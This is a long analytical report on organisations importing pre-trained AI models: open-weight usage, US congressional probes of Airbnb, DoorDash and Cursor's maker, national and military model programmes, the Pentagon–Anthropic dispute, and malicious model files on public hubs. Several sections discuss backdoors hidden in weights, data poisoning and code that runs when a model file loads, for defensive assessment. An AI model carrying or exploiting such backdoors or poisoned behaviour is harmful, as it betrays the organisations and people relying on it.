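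Open-weight models account for a much larger share of tokens than of spending at Vercel, a company that hosts software and runs a similar service. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that they handled 56% of Vercel's tokens in August, up from 13% in April, but accounted for 14% of spending. Anthropic alone received 64%. These figures imply that an average token from a closed model cost almost eight times as much as one from an open-weight model. A Vercel manager attributed the pattern to customers now sending tasks that don't need the best model to the cheapest one that is good enough. A company might use an open-weight model to sort thousands of messages and an expensive closed model to answer the difficult ones, so it would appear in the figures for both.

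An open-weight model reached through a router is still a hosted model, so the 60% does not mean that most American users control their own copy. 一色, the editor of a Japanese technology site, notes in *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも* that several companies may run the same model on OpenRouter, and that which one handles a request can depend on the settings. A user worried about data exposure therefore has to check who runs the model and where, as well as who made it.

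### Three companies under investigation

Three American companies have had to explain their choices to Congress. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China began investigating the use of Chinese open-weight models. They obtained documents, written answers and briefings from Airbnb (home rentals), DoorDash (food delivery) and Anysphere (maker of the programming tool Cursor). The 60% and 41% figures come from their report of 20 November. The committees want restrictions on Chinese models, and the title of the announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), reflects their tone. The companies' answers are more useful than the committees' conclusions, though the committees decided which answers to publish.

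Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The second task is similar to the agency's, but Airbnb summarises more cases in a day than the agency would in four years. In July, Airbnb had said that its AI work ran overwhelmingly on American models, with a limited number of Chinese ones, as Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reported. The two accounts could both be true, because the daily figures are given without a total for Airbnb's AI work.

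DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each. That threshold is low, so the number of families is weak evidence of heavy dependence. If spending on each family only just reached the threshold, the total would be $125,000, a trivial amount for a company of that size. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so nobody could have learned of the use from such invoices or contracts.

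Anysphere's customers did not know that they were using a Chinese model either. In March 2026 the company launched Composer 2 and presented it as its own programming model. Within a day, an outside developer found a model name in Cursor's network traffic that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anysphere confirmed the connection within hours, and one of its founders admitted that it should have named the base model from the start. It did so in May with Composer 2.5, which has the same base. 一色 cites the case as an example of Chinese models spreading without users noticing. A company that had approved Cursor for its programmers would have listed only an American firm in its record of suppliers. The Trump administration has since considered making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration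 weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, but such a rule would not reveal the origin of a model that the user believed to be American.

### Reasons for choosing these models

All three companies told the committees that they choose models on performance, cost, speed of response and flexibility, and that Chinese open-weight models compete on each. Airbnb complained of the "limited flexibility" of closed models, and its chief executive had earlier called Qwen "fast and cheap" (Jones, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, 2026). In their letter to DoorDash, the committees' chairmen acknowledged that the models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation (quoted in House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

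DoorDash had another reason for using an imported model in code review. A co-founder said in July that the company had added Kimi K2.6 to its internal review system, and that the system did better than with American models alone, according to 观察者网's *给特朗普送外卖的公司用中国AI，美议员忍不了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the investigation. The report quotes no figures from him, but his claim fits Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument about algorithmic monoculture, in that a second model can be worth importing for its differences even if it is no better than the first.

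The committees say that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, but most comparisons give a smaller gap. OpenRouter estimates that Chinese open models are 60 to 90% cheaper, which means an American model would cost 2.5 to 10 times as much. The prices that 一色 collected in August 2026 give a similar gap. The table shows the cost of a million input tokens plus a million output tokens.

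| Model | Maker | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 (based on Kimi K2.5) | Anysphere | $3.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.AI | $5.80 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | $18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | $30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $35 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | $60 |

Price comparisons are fairest between models of similar quality. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 had almost the same score in one public ranking of programming ability, and GLM-5.2 cost about a fifth as much. Kimi K3 came first in that ranking but fourth in a broader index of several abilities, so value for money depends on the task. Prices per token can also mislead, because one model may need far more tokens than another to finish the same job.

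The committees attribute the low prices partly to state support, and say that leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money. If so, a developer may well raise the price of its hosted service later. The argument applies less to Airbnb, which runs Qwen through American service providers and pays Alibaba nothing. Alibaba's losses on training made the weights free, but they don't reduce what those providers charge for servers.

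### What rich companies show about scarcity

None of these companies is short of money. SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion in shares for Anysphere, and Airbnb and DoorDash are large public companies. Their choices show that companies with ample money also import models, and that many organisations would probably keep doing so if training became much cheaper. These companies may still be limited by capability, because a rich food delivery company can lack a team that has trained a large language model.

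Anysphere is the hardest to describe as limited in resources. It reportedly devoted 85% of the computing power behind Composer 2.5 to further training of Kimi K2.5. If the other 15% is Moonshot's original training, Anysphere used more than five times as much computing power to adapt the model as Moonshot had used to make it, a far larger effort than the agency's fine-tuning. Anysphere could probably have afforded to train a base model, so importing one would mainly have saved time and avoided the risk of a failed training run.

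The start-up Lindy is a better example of financial pressure. It moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, which its chief executive told CNBC saves millions of dollars. Lindy was short of money to run a model, and price affected which one it imported, but it was already importing a model before the move. The usage data mostly record such choices between imported models, so they are weak evidence on why organisations don't train their own.

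The three companies also drew the committees' attention in an unusual way. Airbnb's chief executive had praised Qwen in public, DoorDash's co-founder had praised Kimi, and an outsider had exposed Anysphere. A town council or small hospital using the same models is unlikely to attract a congressional letter. Bot Mutiny reports that the committees themselves call the companies "illustrative, not exhaustive".

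### Safeguards and exit plans

Uren quotes DoorDash, which gave the most detailed account of its safeguards. It accepts only secure file formats, which keeps out most malicious code. It also checks each file's hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters the file. This catches tampering after the hash was recorded, but not a backdoor that was already there. DoorDash treats everything a model produces or proposes to do as untrusted, and has several overlapping controls in case one fails. These last two measures limit the damage from undetected hidden behaviour.

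Airbnb's main reported safeguard is to run the models on American servers. According to IANS, the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Running the models there does not address any hidden behaviour in their weights.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, told Smalley (*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026) that companies will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to reduce their initial costs. DoorDash's answer to investigators is evidence against so broad a claim, though the company was describing its own controls and outsiders have not tested them. Montgomery's prediction may be more accurate for organisations without a security team. The agency could copy DoorDash's file checks in an afternoon, but building the overlapping controls would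 take staff it may not have.

Companies could replace Chinese models easily in most uses, but more slowly in a few. DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, while one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. That supports Sharma's view that dependence on the weights is still shallow. Airbnb was already using 13 models in 2025, including some from OpenAI and Google, so it has alternatives, but it would still have to fine-tune and test a new base model before replacing the one that summarises its support cases.

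Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. It also has a commercial reason, since its new owner, SpaceX, develops the Grok models, which Cursor has helped to train, and would presumably prefer Cursor to use them. Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* describes the move as under consideration, so the case does not yet show how long such a change takes.

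### Are the security findings too vague?

The committees' fifth finding is that the risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable, and that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in their behaviour. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy". He argues that any AI system may carry hard-to-detect risks, and that organisations should allow for them wherever the model was made. He worries more that American developers will fail to offer a competitive open-weight model and that China will win the market.

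Uren is right that the difficulty of finding a backdoor is no evidence that one exists. If it were, it would count equally against American models whose weights outsiders can't inspect. According to Bot Mutiny, the report does cite more specific evidence from researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. That is a risk to the importer, and anyone with the weights can test for it.

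Other examples in the report concern a different danger, that attackers will use open-weight models. The committees warn that a new open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) can build complete cyberattacks, and that an attacker who breached South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These are reasons to worry about the release of powerful weights. A bank that had never imported a model could have suffered the same attack, and a company that stopped using DeepSeek would be no safer from criminals who continued. Only the evidence about how a model behaves inside the importer's own systems is relevant to deciding whether to import it.

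### Losing access to a model

A provider can withdraw a hosted model from all its users at once. When Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, was suspended in June 2026, its users needed a replacement, and some reportedly moved to Chinese models. This is plausible because the Chinese share of OpenRouter's traffic was rising quickly at the time. But that share had been rising for months, and DeepSeek had released a cheap, capable new model in late April, so the traffic alone doesn't show how much the suspension contributed.

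Vercel's figures suggest that most spending stayed with Anthropic. The company received at least 61% of spending on Vercel's service in every month from December to August, including June. Fable 5 had 13.2% of spending in July, so customers were using it again by then. Most of them used it less in August, and more of those who cut back switched to Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 than to any other model. Some users may still have left for Chinese models, because a move to very cheap models would hardly show up in spending.

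A supplier can also drop a single customer. On 28 August 2026, after SpaceX had bought Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the final date. Cursor offers models from several makers, so it would not have to shut down. But the notice was about eleven weeks, less than half of the six months that DoorDash might need for its most difficult replacement. Cursor had done nothing wrong as a user of the models, and testing them could not have predicted the loss, because it resulted from a change in Cursor's ownership.

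That autumn, Anysphere was under pressure from an American supplier that was withdrawing its hosted models and from American politicians who objected to the Chinese weights of Kimi K2.5. Moonshot could not withdraw those weights, so the only threat to Anysphere's use of them came from the United States.

Chinese suppliers are changing their terms too. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which will matter more to a company like Airbnb than to the agency. Beijing is also reportedly considering export limits that would affect both, but mainly through future releases.

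| Event | User of a hosted model | Holder of downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier suspends a model | Loses it at once, with any fine-tuned version on the supplier's servers | Keeps a working copy but may get no more fixes |
| The supplier drops one customer | Loses all of that supplier's models when the notice ends | Keeps the copy, though a cloud company that runs it could still end its service |
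| The supplier changes its terms | Has to accept them or leave | Can normally keep the current version on the old terms; the next one comes on the new terms |
| The maker's government limits exports | May lose access | Keeps the current version and may not get later ones |
| The user's own government bans the model | Has to stop using it | Has to stop, and also find every copy and adapted version |

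The last row is the only case where downloaded weights offer no protection, and a public agency could face it. An order made public in October 2026 banned DeepSeek from the systems of American federal civilian agencies, Mint reports. A hosted model would be easier to remove, because the agency could close its account. With downloaded weights, the agency would have to know which of its tools contained the banned model, including tools bought from companies like Anysphere.

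In the other cases, downloaded weights mainly give the agency more time to switch models. It could keep summarising files with its existing copy while it fine-tuned and tested another base model on its 2,000 examples. If it relied on a hosted model, it would have to do that work within the notice period or, if there was no notice, go without summaries until the work was finished. It could reduce that risk by testing a second supplier's model in advance and repeating the tests whenever either model changed.

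## Case reports: national AI programmes and armed forces

Governments and armed forces have far more money than the agency, yet many of them also use models that others developed. South Korea set out to fund models with no foreign parts but found Chinese weights in one of the leading entries. Singapore trained a small model from scratch, then switched to adapting other developers' models. Switzerland has used only its own weights and accepts that its model is less capable. Chinese military researchers built on Meta's Llama. The Pentagon relies on commercial suppliers and has been trying to remove one of them since early 2026.

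These cases became known because a government announced a programme, an outsider compared two sets of weights or a researcher read Chinese military journals. A ministry that imports a model quietly, or gives up before it has anything to announce, leaves no such record. The cases therefore show how importing happens and what people argue about afterwards, but not how often it goes wrong.

### South Korea: whose weights are they?

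South Korea's science ministry started its contest in 2025 with five teams, whose models were meant to rival the leading American and Chinese ones. The state lends the teams chips, which came to about 768 Nvidia B200s in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). At 40% of their theoretical peak, a thousand B200s could do roughly 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations in six months, almost eight times what the 30-billion-parameter model in the earlier cost example needed. This is more than enough to train a good mid-sized model, but it leaves little room for failed attempts at a very large one.

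The tender defined an "own" model as a domestic one whose makers had done everything from design to pre-training, with no licensing issues over other companies' models (The Asia Business Daily's *네이버클라우드, AI 모델 '독자성' 논란에 "자체 기술로 교체 가능"* (2026)). Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, entered HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, the only one of the first five models to handle images and sound as well as text. In early January 2026 it emerged that the encoders for images and sound came from Alibaba's Qwen. The image encoder reportedly made up about 12% of the model's parameters.

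Critics used statistical measures to compare the encoder's weights with Qwen's. Networks that start training from different random numbers normally end up with unrelated weights, so a close match suggests copying. But the method can mislead. Critics had just accused another contestant, Upstage, of copying a Chinese model on similar grounds. They had compared layers whose weights are much alike in almost any model, and they apologised after Upstage opened its records to public inspection.

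Naver admitted the import at once and said it had already disclosed it in its technical report. ZDNet Korea's *독자 AI '프롬 스크래치' 논란 재점화* (2026) reports that Naver called the reasoning part of the model the "brain", which it said it had trained from scratch, and an encoder only an "optic nerve". Naver said it had its own image technology but chose Qwen's for compatibility and efficiency. It also pointed out that Qwen's audio model builds on OpenAI's speech recognition and another Qwen model on Google's image recognition. A "Chinese" component can therefore contain American work, so a record of the whole chain is more useful than the nationality of the last company in it.

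The comparison with an optic nerve understates the encoder's role. As critics pointed out, the encoder also affects which parts of a picture the model treats as important, so a hidden fault in it could make the model miss one kind of object while still reasoning well about everything else.

A ministry official conceded during the dispute that "from scratch" was abstract and had no agreed standard. On 15 January the ministry settled on a minimum condition that a team may use open-source designs but must reset the weights and train them itself. It then dropped Naver from the contest, according to The Asia Business Daily's *네이버, 국가대표 AI 탈락 '충격'* (2026). The dispute was about the encoders in Naver's entry, not its language model, although The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* describes the entry as a fine-tuned version of overseas models.

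Requiring teams to reset the weights makes sense for security because it erases any backdoor that another developer trained into them. It doesn't protect against poisoned training data or faulty code, which a team can still import. The ministry said it was concerned about outside control, including the possibility that Alibaba might later change its licence, though a change would mainly affect future versions. The case is evidence of dependence on another developer's model, but no public account of the dispute reports harmful behaviour in Qwen's encoder.

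Naver finished its own encoder in early March, about seven weeks after its elimination. The encoder reportedly performs as well as Qwen's and recognises a *hareubang*, a traditional stone figure from the island of Jeju, which global encoders label only as a "statue" (ZDNet Korea's *네이버, 중국 AI 모델 걷어낸다* (2026)). The performance claim has not been independently tested, but the speed of development supports Naver's statement that it had imported Qwen's encoder for convenience. A team without Naver's earlier image model would have needed longer. In April the company had not decided whether to replace the encoder in the version already released, so anyone who had downloaded that version still had the Qwen weights.

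### What a home-grown model costs in performance

After the ministry eliminated Naver and NC AI, three teams remained in the contest, and it opened a second-chance round. Both companies declined to enter, as did Kakao. A start-up official told Korea JoongAng Daily (*Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms*, 2026) that just forming and running a large consortium was a heavy burden for a small firm. Motif Technologies, a start-up, eventually took the open place.

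In August the ministry reported that the gap between the best Korean model and the world's best had narrowed from 19 points in January to 16 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The best Korean score had risen from 32 to 47 and the best foreign score from 51 to 63, according to 이's *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출* (2026). But the Korean model that scored 47 was Motif's, and the ministry eliminated Motif the same day because it scored lower on practical use, so the three remaining teams were more than 16 points behind.

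A model's measured performance depends heavily on the test. SK Telecom's A.X K2 scored at least 31 on one index in August, about half the leader's 63. By December, a new version of that index gave it 9, against 66 for the leader, as IT之家's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分* reports. The two versions use different tests, so the lower score does not mean the model got worse. The newer tests probably expose weaknesses that the older ones missed. LG's results are more encouraging. Its K-EXAONE 2.5 narrowly beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on three of four measures in November, though LG ran the tests itself and Flash is a lightweight model (이's *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다* (2026)).

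The government has nevertheless built the preference for domestic models into a public service, AI for Everyone, which it planned to launch on 15 December. Each consortium must run at least 50% of its usage on its own Korean-trained models and at least another 30% on those of other Korean companies. Foreign models can account for at most 20%, and the state doesn't fund that share. The government says the service reaches 90% of the performance of paid foreign services, but an industry source in the same report says it hasn't published how it measured this. In February 2027 the ministry will choose the final two teams, which will get the first offer to join a roughly 5 trillion won project to build a frontier model.

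### Singapore: from its own small model to an imported base

AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch. The models, released in 2023, were meant to handle Southeast Asian languages better than Western models did. The larger one had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 980 billion tokens. Training took 22 days on 256 Nvidia A100 chips, according to AI Singapore's model card. In December 2023 the government announced S$70 million for a national language model programme.

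The later versions start from other developers' weights, first Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma and then, in November 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Alibaba had pre-trained that model on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, and AI Singapore and Alibaba then trained it further on more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text.

The rule of six shows why this appealed to a small programme. Training the first 7-billion-parameter model took about 4.1 × 10²² operations. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10²². With less than half the computation, Singapore got a model more than four times as large that had already been trained on 37 times as much text.

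At its release, the Qwen version ranked first among open models of under 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore also developed the tests, so the ranking mainly shows that the model does well on what its makers set out to improve. The ranking also can't show how much of the result came from the local text and how much from a stronger base model.

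AI Singapore calls a model its own because of the regional data and testing, even if the weights came from elsewhere. Naver's entry would easily have met that standard. Users can at least see from the name Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 that the new model is built on Qwen, whereas the name of Anysphere's Composer 2 didn't show its origin. AI Singapore also kept offering a Gemma version, so it has an American base to fall back on. Knowing a model's origin matters more when others build on it. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, for example, used a SEA-LION model based on Google's Gemma, so a fault in Gemma's weights could have passed through two national projects before it reached an Indonesian user.

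### Switzerland: training from scratch in public

Switzerland's Apertus model comes from two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The Swiss team takes having its own model to mean that anyone can examine how it was made. It published the weights, the training methods, intermediate versions and the means to reconstruct the training data.

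The team could do this because the state already owned Alps, a supercomputer with more than 10,000 suitable chips, and training used up to 4,096 of them at a time. By the rule of six, the larger model needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 4.4 million H100-hours at the speed assumed earlier. Renting that capacity at $2.74 an hour would cost about $12 million before staff, experiments and failed runs, which a small, rich country can afford but few public agencies could.

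In the team's own comparison of general knowledge and reasoning, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus averaged 67.5, against 67.3 for Llama 3.1 70B and 69.8 for Qwen2.5 72B, both about a year older. Apertus was further behind in mathematics and programming. That might not matter to the agency, because summarising case files in several languages is close to what Apertus does best. Swisscom, the national telecoms company, began offering the model to its business customers at release, so a Swiss agency could use it without sending files abroad.

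Even Apertus took much of its training text from public collections that other people had gathered from the web, and its team used another developer's model to score answers in the last stage of training. Open data lets outsiders look for poisoned documents and trace a fault once somebody has noticed it. But nobody can read all 15 trillion tokens, so a fault could still go unnoticed.

### ChatBIT

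Armed forces have a further reason to hide which base model they use, since an enemy who knows it can practise attacks on it. The best-known military case is ChatBIT, which researchers from China's Academy of Military Sciences and other institutions described in 2024. They fine-tuned Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama model to gather intelligence from open sources and answer military questions. Reuters reported that they used only about 100,000 military dialogue records.

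If each record held 1,000 tokens, the fine-tuning text came to 100 million tokens, the same as in the agency's example. Fine-tuning on it would take five to six GPU-hours and cost about $15 at the price used earlier. It is easy to see why even a military research body would feel pressure to import a pre-trained model, since the records were the only scarce input it had to supply.

According to *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), the researchers reported that ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another model built on Llama, on BLEU and ROUGE, which count how many words and phrases in a model's answer also appear in a reference answer. A model trained on military records will naturally sound more like a military reference answer, whether or not its facts are more accurate. The researchers also gave examples, including a question about the US Army Research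 Laboratory that ChatBIT answered correctly and Vicuna got wrong.

The researchers argued that ChatBIT was ready to support operations, but a few good answers and a higher word overlap don't establish that. Vicuna, a general chatbot from early 2023, was a weak baseline for a specialised model. Reuters noted that the researchers had not explained how they defined performance or said whether ChatBIT was in service. Cheung's account mentions no test for hidden behaviour in the weights, although a company in a rival country had produced them.

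Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Joelle Pineau, then a senior AI researcher at Meta, called 100,000 records a drop in the ocean and questioned what they could have added. Her point is fair for ChatBIT's reasoning ability but weaker for its vocabulary and style, which fine-tuning can change with little data. Meta could not recall the weights, and Cheung calls such licence terms "paper tigers". A few days after the report, Meta said it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

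Cheung describes another experiment, in which researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second program made quick adjustments. In a simulation, the combination raised the score for successful jamming by about 25 to 31%. This result is more informative than ChatBIT's because it measures performance on a task, but a simulated radar can't show what a real opponent would do.

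### The Chinese military and DeepSeek

A good domestic model gave the Chinese military an alternative to Llama. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, searched a military procurement site and found dozens of notices over six months for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The site posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, so even 90 such notices would be one in 50,000. The notices show that units want the tools but are little evidence of how many units use them, and secret purchases presumably don't appear on the site.

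Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the largest went to 100 Trust, a Shanxi company that is eligible for classified work and builds its equipment mainly on Huawei's processors and AI chips. The military no longer needs a foreign base model, and it can run the domestic one on chips that the United States can't withhold. But DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips, and if the American agencies' accusations of distillation are right, V3 also learned from American models.

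For security purposes, DeepSeek is still an imported model, because the military didn't train it. Chinese military authors disagree about whether to trust it. Supporters at the National University of Defense Technology claim that training it takes about 40% less energy than training models of GPT-4's class. According to another paper, it is an eighth of GPT-4's size and small enough for drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or energy use, so nobody outside the company can check either comparison.

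Sceptics at an army artillery academy say that R1 is too large for small vehicles and drones, and that the "more compact" V3 fits but sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. The full versions of R1 and V3 are the same size, so the sceptics may have meant smaller models derived from them, which makes it hard to know which model produced the dangerous outputs. Other evaluations reported varying response times, results that were hard to reproduce on a disrupted network, and samples too small to support firm conclusions.

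Some authors worry that DeepSeek's openness could help an enemy manipulate it or extract data. Supporters of wider use recommend having several parties verify the model, adding watermarks to trace copies and strengthening log-in checks. Like DoorDash's file checks, these measures help against tampering but could miss a backdoor that was there from the start. A more useful safeguard, proposed repeatedly in the Chinese literature, is to require that a human keep authority over what the system proposes. However, this takes time that many of the same authors hope the model will save.

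### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Its dispute with Anthropic began over Claude's terms of use. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and would not let a supplier decide which operations were acceptable, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

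On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued under two laws in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
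|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law specific to defence | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Evidence that weighed most | Officials' own statements tying the ban to Anthropic's public criticism | Claude's refusal to answer one agency's researchers, and Anthropic's objection to a possible operation |
| Result | The designation is unlawful retaliation | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic |

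The judges disagreed more about the law than about Anthropic's conduct. Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the company had no backdoor access to models running in national security systems. In her view, Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model (MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*). She also noted that days before the ban, Hegseth had proposed compelling Anthropic to supply its technology, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that what counts is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

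The majority feared that Anthropic could build a refusal into a future version of Claude, which would then fail during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the government raised the possible loss of life. Any imported model that refuses some requests carries this risk, even if its supplier means well. But Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, which makes them easier to test for than a backdoor. If Lin was right about access, Anthropic also couldn't change a version already running on a closed military system. The Pentagon could have tested each new version on the tasks it needed and kept the old one until the new one passed.

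The disagreement was over who decides what the model may be used for, which such tests would not have settled. Lin observed that the Pentagon could have chosen another supplier without calling Anthropic a security risk. The government was still discussing using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in sensitive work, which suggests that it found the company's models hard to replace.

The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s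 Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

### Should armed forces have their own models?

While the Pentagon worried that a supplier would have too much control over a military model, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) worry in *Mind the Gap* that nobody has enough control. Military and other safety-critical systems need complete provenance, which the paper calls traceability. Commercial models can't provide it, because their training data comes from across the web and from unknown workers who write, label and score examples. An enemy could plant poisoned web pages or pay somebody to give misleading scores. It can also buy access to the same commercial model and practise attacks that may still work after the military has fine-tuned its copy.

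Developers train commercial models on information about ordinary people, which attackers can sometimes extract. Khlaaf and colleagues also fear that this information will help armed forces choose targets. They conclude that military systems may need to be kept separate from commercial models, and they ask governments to assess whether military-only models are feasible.

They concede that such models would still make mistakes and that attackers could still extract data from their outputs. Extraction matters less on a closed network, where an enemy sees few outputs, but that is also true of a commercial model run there. Separation would mainly improve traceability, and only if the military also avoided public data. If a defence ministry trained its own model on the text used for Apertus, it would control the weights, but the training data could still include poisoned pages.

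The paper has stronger evidence of what attackers could do than of what they have done. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that their examples of deadly military AI, the Israeli targeting systems Gospel and Lavender, are not built on commercial language models. They describe no case in which an enemy used a poisoned commercial model against an armed force. This absence offers little reassurance, because a military that suffered such an attack would have good reason to keep it secret and might not recognise it.

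Defenders of commercial models reply that models built separately are less capable, and results from the national programmes support this. South Korea gave several strong companies chips and a clear goal, and their models are still well behind the best. A military-only model would have fewer users to find its faults and, if its makers avoided public text, far less training data. An army with a weaker model might miss a real threat, which can also lead to deaths. This argument is weaker for narrow tasks. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that a small model for one purpose can do better than a general one, and a program that recognises vehicles in aerial photographs doesn't need general language ability.

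Whether separation is worth its cost therefore depends on the task. Suppose a commercial model is worth $5 million a year more to a supply depot than a military-only one, and a hidden fault there could do $20 million in damage. Separation is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of that fault by more than 25 percentage points, which is unlikely. If the same model helped to choose targets, and a fault could do $5 billion in damage, a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point would be enough. An army could reasonably import a model for the depot and build a narrow one for targeting, as long as the depot model's output could not reach the targeting system.

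## Measurements of public model hubs: unsafe files, weak provenance and reuse

Hugging Face holds more than two million models, and anyone can upload one. Some of its files run malicious code when opened, but these appear to be rare, and users can avoid most of the danger by choosing a safer file format. Scanners flag many more files than turn out to be malicious, and developers keep using flagged files. Finding out which other models a model was built from is harder, because that depends largely on what its uploader chose to write down.

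### Why opening a model file can run code

Software saves a model by turning its many connected parts into one long file, and rebuilds those parts when it loads the file. Python's pickle format stores instructions for the rebuilding alongside the model's numbers. Most are routine steps, such as creating a list or filling in a table. But during loading, the instructions can also call other functions installed on the computer, including ones that delete files or send data over the network.

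Hugging Face's safetensors format stores a model's numbers without any executable code. Each file starts with a short description of each block of numbers (its name, size and position), followed by the numbers themselves. The code that defines how the model calculates usually comes from a standard library. Some model makers supply their own scripts instead, and a user who lets them run is again exposed to the risk of malicious code.

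Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, warn that a format can look like plain data and still be dangerous. They examined Keras and Skops, two tools that can save a whole model as a written description. The loading software reads the description and builds the parts it names, so if the software accepts the wrong names, the description works like a program. Safetensors is safer mainly because its files can describe much less. The researchers found six previously unknown flaws of this general kind in Keras and Skops, each of which let a model file run an attacker's code. Google's security team told them that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". The developers have since fixed the flaws.

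Pickle files are still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories (a repository is one model's page and files) that were less than about a year old, and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. An importer that rejects pickle files would therefore lose at most about a tenth of these models, which seems a small sacrifice for blocking the best-known kind of attack.

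### How many files are malicious?

The answer depends heavily on what counts as malicious and on whether anyone checks the alarms.

| Scan | What it examined | What it counted | Found | Check by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, to April 2025 | 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories | "Unsafe or suspicious" contents | 51,700 models | None reported |
| Hugging Face's pickle labels, in Qin and colleagues | 8,859 pickle files | Files with the label "unsafe" | 21 files | All 21 harmless |
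| Monitored loading, 2026 | 77,974 files | Attempts to take over the computer | 23 files | All 23 malicious |

Protect AI, a security company whose scanner Hugging Face uses, has the largest total, with 51,700 models flagged. The scanner flags content that could be dangerous, whether or not it does anything harmful, so these should be read as models worth checking.

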